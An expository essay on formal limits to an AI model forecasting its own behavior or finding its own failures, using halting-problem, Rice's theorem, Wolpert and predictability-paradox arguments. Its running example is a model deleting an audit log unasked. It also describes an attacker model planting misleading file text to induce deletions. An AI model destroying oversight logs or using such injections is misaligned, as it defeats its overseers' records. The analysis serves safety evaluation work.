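# Formal limits on an AI system predicting its own behavior or finding its own failures

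## What does it mean for an AI system to predict itself or attack itself?

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a program can answer. Several of its founding results, from the 1930s, concern programs that analyze other programs or themselves. The best known is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop running on that input. People often cite this and related results to argue that an AI system can never reliably predict its own behavior, or can never establish that it has no dangerous flaws.

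Whether the results support any of that depends on what, exactly, the system has to do. There are two tasks here, and it is easy to run them together. A self-forecast is a statement that a system makes in advance about what it will do in a described situation. Self-red-teaming is a system's search for inputs on which it, or a copy of it, behaves in an unwanted way. (Red-teaming is the security trade's word for attacking a system on its owner's behalf, to find the weak spots before somebody else does.)

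Developers now use models to test models. For one release in September 2026, an investigator model probed the new model in about 4,100 sessions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) observes that tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet. Developers therefore have a reason to ask a model directly how it would behave.

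### A model and a log file

Suppose a company uses a language model, M, as an agent on its server and tells it to free up disk space. M can list files and run commands, and it has access to a log of who did what on the machine. M might delete the log or leave it alone, and the company would much rather keep it.

M is a program, a fixed procedure that turns an input into an output. Its input is everything that reaches it: the instruction, the file listing, and the text each command returns. Its output is the text it produces, including commands, one of which could delete the log.

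The form of a correct forecast depends on how M's text is generated. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every candidate next token (a word or a piece of one). If the software always takes the most likely token, a setting called temperature 0, the output is deterministic. The same input then leads to the same command every time, so the correct forecast is an action. If the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the output is sampled. M may then delete the log in one rollout, or complete run, and leave it intact in another that starts from the same situation, so the correct forecast is a probability, such as 3 deletions in 100 rollouts. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a study of introspection in language models, includes a test of each kind of forecast. In one, the model has to name the first, second or third word of the answer it would give to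 a question at temperature 0. In the other, it reads an ethical dilemma and has to predict the probabilities that its "future self" will assign to two actions after reasoning step by step.

A forecast also needs a definite target. "What will you do when the disk is full?" describes a situation that thousands of different inputs would fit. Blandfort and Pawar deal with this by using rates. In one of their evaluations, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each subject when the user pushes back, and asked the model to predict those rates. They gave it only a description in some cases and the exact test questions in others.

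A forecaster, F, predicts what M will do. F may be M itself, which makes the forecast and then acts, possibly with the forecast still in its input. F may be a frozen copy of M, saved before the job began and kept on another machine, so its forecast need never reach M. Or F may be a different system that has no access to M's internals but may have more computing power or records of what M did on other servers.

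It matters which of these F is. An engineer with a frozen copy and the exact input can run the copy instead of asking it what it would do. One rollout is enough if M is deterministic, and a few hundred give a decent estimate if M is sampled. If she asks the copy what it would do, its answer is not guaranteed to match what it does when run.

### Three questions of different form

Write x for an input and M(x) for what M does on it. One can then ask:

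- What is M(x), for this particular x?
- Is there an x on which M deletes the log?
- Is there no x on which M deletes the log?

A self-forecast predicts M(x), the system's own output on a given input x. A correct forecast covers only that input, or a batch of similar ones. In self-red-teaming, the system searches for an input x on which M fails. One example is enough, and a system that finds one may still be very bad at forecasting M on ordinary inputs. The company would most like to know that no such x exists, but neither task can establish this by itself, because a forecast leaves other inputs untested and a search that finds nothing may have missed a failure.

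The questions about existence need to specify both the unwanted behavior and the range of inputs. If the owner types "delete the log", M will presumably delete it, and nobody would count that as a failure. The unwanted behavior should therefore be something like "M deletes the log when nobody with authority has asked it to". The range of inputs matters because an attacker may control only part of what M reads. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained to find failures in other models. It may alter only limited parts of the input, such as a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and never the user's own privileged instructions. M might be safe against every attack of that kind and still fail on some text that no realistic attacker could give it.

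A model that samples its output gives nearly every string of words some probability, however small, so there is nearly always some possible rollout in which M deletes the log. Taken literally, then, the question "could M delete the log?" nearly always has the answer yes, and the company learns nothing from the answer. It is more useful to ask whether there is an input on which M deletes the log with probability above some threshold, such as one in a thousand.

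The OpenAI attacker writes an attack into a file, sends it to the target model, checks what that model did, and revises the file. Its possible goals include getting the target to delete a directory, which is close to the case of M. An F working this way might plant a line about "obsolete logs" in a downloaded document, run a copy of M, find the log still there, and rewrite the line. OpenAI's attacker is a separate model from its targets, so this is self-red-teaming only in a loose sense. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes the strict version, in which a single model alternates between attacker and defender, with the attacker going first.

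### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

In computability theory, a yes-or-no question is decidable if a single program finishes with the correct answer in every case. "Is n a prime number?" is decidable because a program can check whether any smaller number greater than 1 divides n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) contrasts this with the question of whether program number n, in a numbered list of all programs, ever finishes when its input is n.

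Whether program n stops on input n is a semi-decidable question, which means that a program can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may never be able to confirm a "no". Running program n on input n confirms a yes if the program stops, but a program still running after a year may stop tomorrow or run forever. The question is also undecidable, which means that no single program answers it correctly for every n. A question can be both, because undecidability rules out only a method that handles both the yeses and the noes. The reverse question, whether program n runs forever on input n, is not even semi-decidable.

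It is easy to misapply the word "undecidable", because it belongs to an endless family of questions and never to one member of the family. Take one M and one input, and ask whether M deletes the log. Consider two very stupid programs, one that always prints "yes" and one that always prints "no". One of them is right. We may not know which, but a program with the correct answer certainly exists, so this lone question is decidable in the technical sense, however hard it may be to answer. What Turing excluded was one method that works across all programs and inputs. (Logicians have a second use of the word, for a single statement that a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes. That is a different property, although the proofs in the two areas resemble each other.)

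### A program can contain its own code

The following argument that self-prediction is impossible is tempting but too quick. To predict itself, a system would need a complete description of itself. That description would be part of the system, so it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

The regress isn't real. Here is a complete program in the language Python:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

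Running it prints that same line, character for character. Programmers call such a program a quine. The text between the quotation marks is a template for the whole line, with a gap at `%r`. The last instruction prints the template with the gap filled by the template itself, in quotation marks. (In a Python template, a doubled percent sign stands for an ordinary one.) *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the construction as a data part plus an instruction part that reads the data and inserts the data into itself. Because the program uses one template twice, it doesn't need to store a description of its description.

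A program can do more with its own text than print it, as Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 with his second recursion theorem. In the version that Zhang and colleagues give, for every computable procedure f that turns each program text into a program text, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), the program that f makes from e's own text. For example, suppose f turns any text x into a program that counts the letters in x. Then some program e counts the letters in e. The same holds for any other computable operation. A programmer may therefore include "get my own source code" as a step in any program, and some program exists that carries out that step.

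The operation can be simulation. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to obtain a program that simulates its own code for at most T steps, where T is chosen beforehand. The limit is needed because a program that began by simulating itself to the end would have to simulate that simulation too, and so on forever, so it would never reach the rest of its instructions.

None of this applies to M if it is deployed the way companies ordinarily deploy language models. M's behavior depends on its weights, the many numbers adjusted during training, and these do not appear in its input. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence does not show complete self-access in current language models. But an engineer could give M access by putting the weights file on the server and letting M run it. So if M can't foresee its own behavior, the reason isn't that a program can never know its own code.

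### Kinds of limit

F's forecast about the log may turn out wrong, or F may search for a bad input and miss one. Either failure could have quite different causes, and what anyone can do about it depends on the cause.

An in-principle limit holds however much computing power or skill the system has. For example, somebody could build M to read F's prediction about it and then do the opposite. If F predicts that M will delete the log, M keeps it, and if F predicts that M will keep the log, M deletes it. F is wrong either way, however fast or clever it is. But the example works only if F gives a definite prediction and M receives it before acting.

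A resource limit comes from the time or memory that a task needs. Suppose M is deterministic and reads exactly 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible inputs is then 50,000 to the power 1,000, or about 10 to the power 4,699. Because that number is finite, F could in principle run M on every input and correctly report whether any leads to a deletion, but no computer will ever finish the job. Resources also limit the search for rare behavior. If M deletes the log in one session out of a million, 4,100 independent sessions have about a 0.4% chance of including a deletion. Anthropic calls its difficulty with very rare behaviors "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations", which is fair for any budget a company could afford. It is still a resource limit, since enough millions of sessions would almost certainly include a deletion.

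A practical limit is a weakness of present systems that better training or tools might remove. For example, M might predict that it would never touch a log file, then delete the log in 30 of 100 rollouts. Mismatches like this are common now. No theorem requires models to predict themselves so poorly, but when Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of a situation, the correlation between self-forecasts and measured behavior was +0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

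## Why can no program predict every program, itself included?

No forecaster F can predict every program correctly, because for any F, somebody can build a program that does the opposite of whatever F predicts. Training can't help F predict that program, though better training might correct M's bad forecasts.

Let F be a program that reads the text of any program and outputs one of two words. F should output "deletes" if the program will at some point delete the log, and "keeps" if it never will, even if it runs forever. Assume that a program's text includes its input.

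### The contrarian program

Here is a contrarian program, C:

1. Get the text of C and call it c.
2. Run F on c.
3. If F outputs "deletes", stop.
4. If F outputs "keeps", delete the log.

Line 1 looks suspicious, but its justification comes shortly. Line 2 is legitimate because F is a program, and one program can contain another. F always finishes with an output, so C always gets past line 2. F is also deterministic, so the copy inside C gives the same output as a copy run separately on the same input.

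If F outputs "deletes", C goes to line 3 and stops with the log intact, so F is wrong. If F outputs "keeps", C goes to line 4 and deletes the log, so F is wrong. F has no other possible output, so every F is wrong about the C that contains it.

Textbooks usually use stopping as the example instead of deleting. Their contrarian program runs forever if F predicts that it will stop, and stops if F predicts that it will run forever. Deciding whether a program stops is called the halting problem, and most authors credit Turing's 1936 paper with the proof that no program can solve it for every program. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the problem nor this proof in that paper. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and the word "halt" doesn't occur in the paper. Kleene gave the familiar argument in a 1952 book, and Martin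 Davis named the problem in 1958.

Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the symbol 0. This is almost the same as our question about the log, with printing in place of deleting. He first showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will go on producing digits forever, and then that solving the printing problem would also solve the first problem. Hamkins and Nenu give a shorter, self-referential proof for printing, and the argument using C closely resembles it. They still find it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit for the halting result, because the printing and halting problems translate so easily into each other.

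Their version avoids line 1. A program q takes the text of a program p as its input, uses F to predict what p does when p reads its own text, and then does the opposite. The trouble comes when q reads q. A table makes it visible, with programs down the side and the texts they read along the top (the entries are invented):

| | reads p1 | reads p2 | reads p3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | **deletes** | keeps | keeps |
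| p2 | keeps | **keeps** | deletes |
| p3 | deletes | deletes | **deletes** |
| q | keeps | deletes | keeps |

The row for q reverses each entry on the bold diagonal, which gives the "diagonal argument" its name. It differs from p1's row in the first column, from p2's in the second, and so on, so q is not on the list. But the full list contains every program, and q would be a program if F were, so F is not a program. Georg Cantor had used the same method to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s.

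In 1965 the computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a three-line contrarian program in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. The program, P, tests T[P], where T is the function that is true of programs that stop. Strachey concluded from the resulting contradiction that T cannot exist. A blog post by egdaylight recounts the reply from a reader, H. G. ApSimon, who pointed out that a contradiction shows that at least one assumption is false, and that Strachey had also assumed that P is a program. T does exist, because every program either stops or doesn't. But if no program computes T, then "test T[P]" is not an instruction that a machine can carry out, so P isn't a program.

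ApSimon was right, and the same point applies to the log. Every program either will or won't delete the log, so a complete and correct set of forecasts exists as a mathematical object, but no program can produce it.

### Where C gets its own text

Kleene's recursion theorem justifies line 1. Let f be the procedure that takes any text t and returns this program: "Run F on t. If F outputs 'keeps', delete the log. Otherwise stop." f is computable because it only pastes t into a template. The theorem therefore guarantees a program c that behaves exactly like f(c), so c runs F on c and does the opposite of what F forecasts.

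The quine trick even gives the program explicitly. In Python, with functions called `F` and `delete_log` already installed on the machine, it fits on one line:

`s = 's = %r; me = s %% s; F(me) == "keeps" and delete_log()'; me = s % s; F(me) == "keeps" and delete_log()`

This program stores its own text under the name `me`, where the quine would print it. The last instruction passes that text to F and deletes the log if F outputs "keeps". Anyone with a copy of F can write this program without knowing how F works.

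### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice generalized the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its text looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it ever deletes the log, although a simple search can determine whether its text contains the word *delete*.

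The proof is a reduction: it shows that a solution to one problem would yield a solution to another that we already know to be unsolvable. Suppose a program D could tell, for every program, whether it ever deletes the log. Take any program a whatsoever, and write a new program from it:

1. Simulate a in a sandbox that has no access to the real log.
2. Delete the log.

The new program deletes the log exactly when a stops, because it reaches line 2 only if a finishes. The sandbox prevents a from deleting the log itself and then running forever. D could therefore determine whether a stops from the new program's text, without anyone running that program. No program can do this for every a, so D doesn't exist.

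The same argument works for properties that have nothing to do with log files. For another property, line 2 becomes "behave like b", where b is some program that has the property. This works whenever a program that runs forever without doing anything lacks the property. If such a program has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead, and a program that decided one would decide the other. It is therefore also undecidable whether a program ever emails a customer's password to a stranger. However, the theorem is about all programs, and whether it limits what can be decided about one particular neural network is a separate question.

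### No forecast has to come back

One could suspect that F fails only because C obtains F's forecast and then does something different, and that a perfect F might be possible if programs were barred from doing this.

A program F that forecasts whether any given program will delete the log must be wrong even about some programs that don't use its forecasts and have no instruction to contradict them. For any program e, let Q(e) be the program that simulates e with e's own text as input and deletes the log if the simulation stops. If F were right about Q(e) for every e, we could use F to decide whether any program stops on its own text. That problem is undecidable, so F is wrong about some Q(e).

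F is wrong about Q(e), where e is a program that takes a text p, works out what F would output for Q(p), runs forever if that output is "deletes", and stops if it is "keeps". If F outputs "deletes" for Q(e), then e runs forever on its own text and Q(e) never deletes the log. If F outputs "keeps", e stops and Q(e) deletes the log. So e contains a copy of F's procedure and uses it to compute the forecast without being given it. The example has to depend on F in some way, because for any single program there is some F that predicts it correctly.

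Eric Hehner, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, takes this dependence as a reason to reject the proof. In *Problems with the Halting Problem*, he argues that we cannot require a halting program to cover the programs that invoke it, and that the proof of incomputability fails without this requirement. Excluding those programs is difficult. If the exclusion covers only programs that call F by name, a programmer can avoid it by copying F's code under another name. If it covers every program that does F's work in any form, applying it requires recognizing those programs. Whether a piece of code computes the same thing as F is a semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no program can decide it for all code.

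The excluded programs can also look ordinary, with no sign of F. For example, no method predicts all programs that search the whole numbers for a solution to some polynomial equation and delete the log if they find one. A reader of such a program would see only an equation and a loop. No method predicts them all because mathematicians have shown how to code the action of any Turing machine into such an equation, as Roger Penrose says in a passage that Hamkins and Nenu quote.

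### Four assumptions about F

The proofs assume that F always answers, is never wrong, covers all programs, and is available to the program it predicts. Dropping any one of these assumptions makes some kind of prediction possible, though the kind varies a good deal depending on which one is dropped.

Start with availability. An engineer can keep both F and its forecasts away from the program that F is about. That program then can't carry out lines 2 to 4, so it can't defy the forecast on purpose. If it is deterministic and stops, she can predict it by running a copy. She still doesn't get an F that works for all programs, as Q(e) shows. (What happens when the forecast does reach its subject is an old puzzle in philosophy, the paradox of predictability.)

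F can always be right if it has to cover only programs that a timer cuts off after T steps, because it can run each one for T steps and report what happened. C doesn't defeat this F. C must run F before it can do the opposite of the forecast, and F takes at least T steps, so the timer cuts C off before it reaches line 3. The log survives, and the correct forecast is "keeps".

A limit on memory has a similar effect. A deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so if it doesn't stop, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. Hamkins and Nenu point out that runs that repeat are easy to recognize. The hard cases are programs that neither stop nor repeat, such as an endless search through larger and larger numbers. A memory limit or a timer makes prediction possible in principle, but it may still take an impractical amount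 of time or memory.

If F may sometimes be wrong, it could always output "keeps" and be right about most programs that people write, but it would be useless. A more useful F would control which kind of error it makes. A checker can output "might delete" whenever it fails to establish that a program is harmless. It then never passes a dangerous program, but it raises false alarms about some safe ones. Type checkers in many programming languages work this way, and programmers tolerate the occasional rejection of code that would have run correctly. F might also give probabilities instead of verdicts, though that has its own difficulties.

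The remaining assumption is that F always answers. Without it, F can avoid false predictions in two ways. It can run the program it is asked about, output "deletes" if the program deletes the log, and otherwise output nothing. Or it can stop the run after an hour and output "don't know". If we add a line to C that makes it stop when F outputs "don't know", C will keep the log, and F will not have predicted it.

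### A checker that may abstain

Abstention is an escape from error, and it has a price that can be stated exactly. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper in the proceedings of the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, define three properties of an AI system:

- The system is *accurate* if, on every instance of a task, it either answers correctly or abstains. If it answers at random, every answer that has any chance of appearing must be correct.
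- A group of people *trusts* the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- The system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The paper's theorem is that no system can have all three. The main example is checking whether programs always stop, but the paper also has a version for "harmful states" that fits the log. Let A be a checker that outputs "harmless", "harmful" or "don't know" for any program. Assume A always finishes and never deletes the log itself. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own text, deletes the log if A outputs "harmless", and otherwise stops.

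If A outputs "harmless", G deletes the log, so A is wrong. If A outputs "harmful", G stops without doing anything, so A is wrong again. An accurate A must therefore output "don't know", in which case G is harmless. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow these steps and conclude that G is harmless, but A can never output that correct verdict itself.

The theorem still holds when the question is only whether a program stops within a time limit. For any limit of T steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it won't stop in that time. An accurate system has to output "don't know" about that program unless the system itself runs for nearly T steps. They also give a version for systems that estimate the probability that a program stops. Even if estimates can be off by 0.25 in either direction, the system must abstain on some program that stops with a probability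 of at least 0.99.

An obvious objection is that the definitions are very strong. A system isn't accurate if it gives one false answer, and it isn't a human-level reasoner if it fails to solve even one instance, however contrived. The paper acknowledges much of this. Its results concern the worst case, a system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances, and looser definitions of the three words may well be compatible. It adds, more speculatively, that programs that call the AI system checking them may not be so far-fetched once such systems are general-purpose.

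The theorem also depends less on the person being human than it seems to. The person can conclude that G is harmless because they assume A is accurate, not because they reason better than A. A can derive "if A is accurate, then G is harmless", but it can't output that G is harmless, because G would then make that verdict false. A second program with "A is accurate" among its axioms could reach the person's conclusion just as easily, but it would have a G of its own, as the paper notes about any improved version of A. A person would have one too. If a program deletes the log when a certain engineer certifies that program as harmless, she can't truthfully certify it, though her colleagues may be able to see that it is safe.

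So the theorem distinguishes a system from outside observers, whether they are humans or machines. The paper distances itself from the philosopher John Lucas and from Penrose, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that human mathematicians can do what no machine can. A standard reply to them is that humans can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either. Similarly, if people trust a checker that is in fact inaccurate, their proof that G is harmless has a false premise, and G may delete the log.

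### Wolpert's inference devices

Every proof so far involves pasting F into another program. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert found a limit on self-prediction that doesn't depend on programs. It requires only that the predictor be embedded, meaning that it is part of the world it predicts.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) starts from a set U of possible histories of a universe, each running from beginning to end. Any fact about the universe is then a function on U that gives the fact's value in each history. The predictor is part of the universe too, so two such functions can describe it. The setup function X gives the predictor's configuration, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no", and each answer occurs in at least one history. Wolpert calls the pair (X, Y) an inference device.

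Let Γ be some fact that can take at least two values, such as what becomes of the log. The device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history where X = x,

Y = 1 if Γ = γ, and Y = −1 if Γ ≠ γ.

In other words, for each question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?", some way of setting up the device guarantees a correct answer. Under this definition, a device succeeds even if the setup has nothing to do with the question and the answer is right by accident, which makes failure more striking.

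Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, needs only two lines to show that no device infers its own conclusion:

1. Let Γ be Y itself, and take the question "Is Y equal to −1?"
2. A correct answer has to be 1 exactly when Y is −1, so it requires Y = −Y, which is true in no history.

In a simple example, a universe has only four possible histories and contains two devices, Alice and Bob (names that Wolpert also uses). Each device has two possible setups, which we can read as questions about the other.

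| History | Alice's question | Bob's question | Alice's answer | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will Bob answer yes? | Will Alice answer yes? | yes | yes |
| 2 | Will Bob answer yes? | Will Alice answer no? | no | no |
| 3 | Will Bob answer no? | Will Alice answer yes? | no | yes |
| 4 | Will Bob answer no? | Will Alice answer no? | yes | no |

Alice is right in all four histories, so Alice infers Bob. But Alice can't infer Alice, because that would require a setup under which Alice answers "yes" exactly when Alice answers "no", which is impossible.

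Bob is right in histories 1 and 4 and wrong in 2 and 3. Different answers wouldn't make both devices right in every history, because in history 2 Alice is right only if the two answers agree, and Bob is right only if they differ. In history 3, these conditions are swapped.

This is an instance of Wolpert's second result. Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, as in the table, where all four combinations appear. No two distinguishable devices can infer each other. The general proof uses the same conflict as history 2. If each device could infer the other, one would have a setup guaranteeing that their answers agree, and the other would have a setup guaranteeing that they differ. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history, where the answers would have to both agree and differ. If the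 laws of the universe never allow those two setups together, this conflict can't arise, and Wolpert notes that mutual inference is then possible.

These results need only four histories, so they don't depend on infinity. They don't depend on limits to computing power either, since they hold even for devices that can do things no program can, in a deterministic universe with no chaos or quantum randomness. They hold even if somebody writes the correct answer into the device beforehand, because the device must still output it. Adding a second predictor to cover the first one's blind spot doesn't help, since the two together count as one device with its own blind spot. Wolpert concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to imagine an intellect that could calculate the whole future from complete knowledge of the present, because no such intellect could exist inside the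 universe it predicts.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it obvious that being part of the universe constrains your predictions about it. It "always seemed pretty obvious to me", he told Scientific American for *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, though he allowed that it is often useful to spell out the assumptions behind an idea. The core of the result is indeed the liar's paradox. The formal version shows how few assumptions the paradox needs and how narrow the resulting limit is. Wolpert proves that for any given fact, some device infers it, so a device can infer whether M deletes the log. The device is guaranteed to fail if what happens to the log always differs from what it predicts, as it would if M read each forecast and did the opposite.

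## What happens when a system is told the forecast of its own action?

Suppose M is about to free up disk space, and its input already includes F's forecast about the log. If M is contrarian, F faces the paradox of predictability. Philosophers argued about this paradox mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, usually with a stubborn person in M's place. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) later reduced it to a few equations.

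Let A be M's action, with 1 for deleting the log and 0 for keeping it. Let P be F's forecast, which F has to print at a fixed time before M acts. F's task is then

P = A.

Two conditions make the task impossible. The revelation condition is that M learns P before it acts. The other condition is a contrary mechanism, which makes A = not-P whenever M learns P. Putting not-P in place of A gives

P = not-P,

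and neither 0 nor 1 solves this equation.

The contrarian program C had to contain F or reconstruct its output, so each F needed its own C. Here M only has to read one digit, so the same M defeats every F, even one with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of M. M doesn't need free will or intelligence, and anyone could build a simple version from a few electrical parts. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red and a green light that flashes green when somebody enters the prediction "red", and red when somebody enters "green".

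### Knowing the answer without being able to give it

F may be able to predict what M will do. Suppose F prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. M will then delete the log, and F can compute this from its own default and M's code. But F can't print the correct answer, 1, because M would read it and keep the log.

Rummens and Cuypers explain this by comparing external and embedded predictors. An external predictor is outside the universe, so its forecast, P\*, is not an event there. An embedded predictor's forecast, P, is an event in the universe, with causes and effects. If the universe is deterministic, its initial state fixes both P and the action, A. The external predictor can still set P\* equal to A, because P\* is not part of that universe. The embedded predictor's forecast is correct only if the initial state happens to make P equal to A, which determinism doesn't guarantee.

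An engineer can't be completely isolated from the system she predicts, but her effect on it can be small enough to ignore. Astronomers can predict the position of Jupiter just as well without accounting for the gravitational pull of their own computers. Similarly, the engineer can write "M will delete the log" in a notebook that M never sees. F can even make both forecasts, printing 0 where M will read it and saving 1 in a private file.

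Scriven (1965) observes in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that a contrarian with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions of its choice. If one forecaster tells M that it will delete the log and another tells M that it will keep it, one of them will be right.

### The dispute about calculating speed

The early papers tried to draw a stronger conclusion from the paradox than that an announced prediction can fail. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a machine can't fully predict its own future. In one of his arguments, as Rummens and Cuypers report it, a computer has to predict whether it will later answer a question, modeled on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, about whether its own information is consistent. They reply that nothing obliges the computer to consider the question, and that a computer that returns an error message for every mathematical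 question is easy to predict.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued from 1960 that a free choice stays "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. He counted a prediction as true only if it would remain true after the person had learned it and believed it. That requirement is strange, because the sentence in the engineer's notebook is true if M deletes the log, even though it would have been false if M had read it. Reading the sentence can change what M does, and therefore whether the sentence is true.

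Scriven dropped the announcement altogether. His predictor keeps the forecast secret, but the person who wants to avoid prediction knows all the predictor's data and can repeat the calculation. The argument is short:

1. Assume the data imply that the avoider will choose a certain option.
2. The avoider repeats the calculation and finds that the predictor expects this option.
3. The avoider chooses another option, so the data implied something false.

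Scriven concluded that the data imply either a false prediction or no prediction, and that such behavior is essentially unpredictable, much as Gödel's theorem shows that some formulas are essentially unprovable.

In 1966 Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes both parties have enough computing power to finish their calculations. Suppose F predicts M by simulating M's whole calculation, which takes at least one step more than M uses, and M has to simulate F in the same way. Then each needs more steps than the other, which is impossible. If F has the larger budget, M runs out of steps before it learns the forecast, and F is right. If M has the larger budget, F never finishes and has to guess.

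Every predictor has some avoider it can't predict, but every avoider also has some predictor that can predict it. Scriven wanted to show that a single avoider could escape all possible predictors, which doesn't follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* (2006) compares his setup to a riddle in which Bill and Hillary are each smarter than anyone else, and we have to say which of them is smartest. Giving the avoider unlimited time doesn't help, because a predictor with unlimited time would wait for the avoider while the avoider waited for the predictor, and neither would ever stop.

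In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good also treated the paradox as a matter of speed. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the paradox disappears only if F may delay its forecast until M has too little time to react. A forecast that arrives a moment before the action is hardly a forecast, so they require F to print P at a fixed time, early enough for M to read it and respond.

I think both sides are right, about different cases. If P is in M's input, M needs almost no computing power to read the forecast and reverse it, so F gains nothing by being faster. When M has to reconstruct a secret forecast, the outcome depends on whether F or M is faster. A developer who wants to predict a contrarian model should therefore keep the forecast out of its input and use more computing power than the model can.

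### What could the predictor be missing?

Dorst says in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the paradox isn't strictly a paradox. It is logically impossible to feed a perfect forecast to a working contrarian device, but we lack an explanation of why. A predictor in a deterministic universe would seem to need the state of the universe at some moment, the laws of nature, and the ability to calculate. Recent explanations differ over which of these it can't have.

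Ismael answers that no part of a universe can know the universe's total state. In Newtonian physics, the facts a predictor has collected never determine the future by themselves, because some further body might always be exerting a force. The predictor would also have to know that its list of facts is complete, and no fact on the list can establish that. In special relativity, some influences on the event cannot yet have reached the predictor when it makes its forecast. For instance, a distant signal could reach M's server just before M acts, although no trace of it could have reached F when F printed P.

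Dorst objects that a predictor could guess what it can't know. It might collect the right facts, correctly assume there are no others, and calculate a forecast from them. That forecast should be true, but the device would still falsify it. Dorst also imagines a small universe with clearly labeled edges that runs on simple rules, like the cells in John Conway's Game of Life. An inhabitant could apparently explore all of it and work out the universe's complete earlier state.

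Dorst's own explanation, which revives an earlier idea of Ismael's, is that the predictor must be wrong about the laws. According to Humeanism, a view named after David Hume, laws of nature summarize everything that ever happens. They don't produce events, just as a melody doesn't produce its notes. The failed forecast is one of those events, so no correct summary could have led the predictor to make it. Dorst admits that this explanation works only if the future doesn't exist yet, which many philosophers deny.

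The behavior of a deterministic program M on an isolated server depends on its code and input. An engineer can give F both in full, so F doesn't need the state of the universe or a theory of natural laws. F can predict everything correctly, including that its printed forecast will fail.

Another of Ismael's points, which she calls interference, does apply here. The printed forecast is itself a cause of M's action, so every calculation of the action has to include the forecast. Victor Gijsbers, whom Dorst cites, instead explains the problem by its resemblance to Turing's proof about programs. Both arguments do use a system that reverses an answer about itself, but the box with two lights poses no undecidable question, because anybody who knows its input can say which light will flash.

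### Forecasts that come true after people react

M could react to a forecast in ways other than doing the opposite. If f describes how M reacts to a forecast P, then its action is A = f(P). The forecast is correct when P = f(P), which means that P is a fixed point of f.

Rummens and Cuypers expect that equations of this kind generally have no solution. That seems too pessimistic. With a yes-or-no forecast, M has only four possible reactions. If it always keeps the log or always deletes it, one forecast is correct. If it does whatever the forecast says, both are correct. Only a contrarian M leaves no correct forecast. With ten possible actions, about 35% of all possible reactions have no fixed point, and the share never rises above 37% however many actions there are. (This counts every reaction equally, and real systems may favor some over others.)

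F has an even better chance of making a correct forecast if it can give probabilities. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a social scientist can publish a forecast that is still correct after the public reacts to it. Grunberg and Modigliani considered market prices, and Simon considered election polls. They reached the same result, which Palacio-Vera (2023) gives in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*: a correct public forecast exists if the reaction is continuous and bounded.

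A sampled M can show how this works. Suppose that if F announces a probability p of deletion, M deletes the log with probability

R(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

M thus becomes less likely to delete the log as the forecast probability of deletion rises. If F's announced forecast is 0, the true probability is 0.9. If the forecast is 0.9, the true probability is 0.36. The correct forecast satisfies p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.9 and p = 0.5625. With that forecast announced, M will delete the log in about 5,625 of 10,000 rollouts.

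The forecasts can be plotted on a square graph, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, each from 0 to 1. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. M's reaction is a straight line that starts on the left edge at 0.9, above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge at 0.3, below it, so it must cross the diagonal. Any other unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must also meet the diagonal, because it can't start below the bottom of the square or end above the top. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

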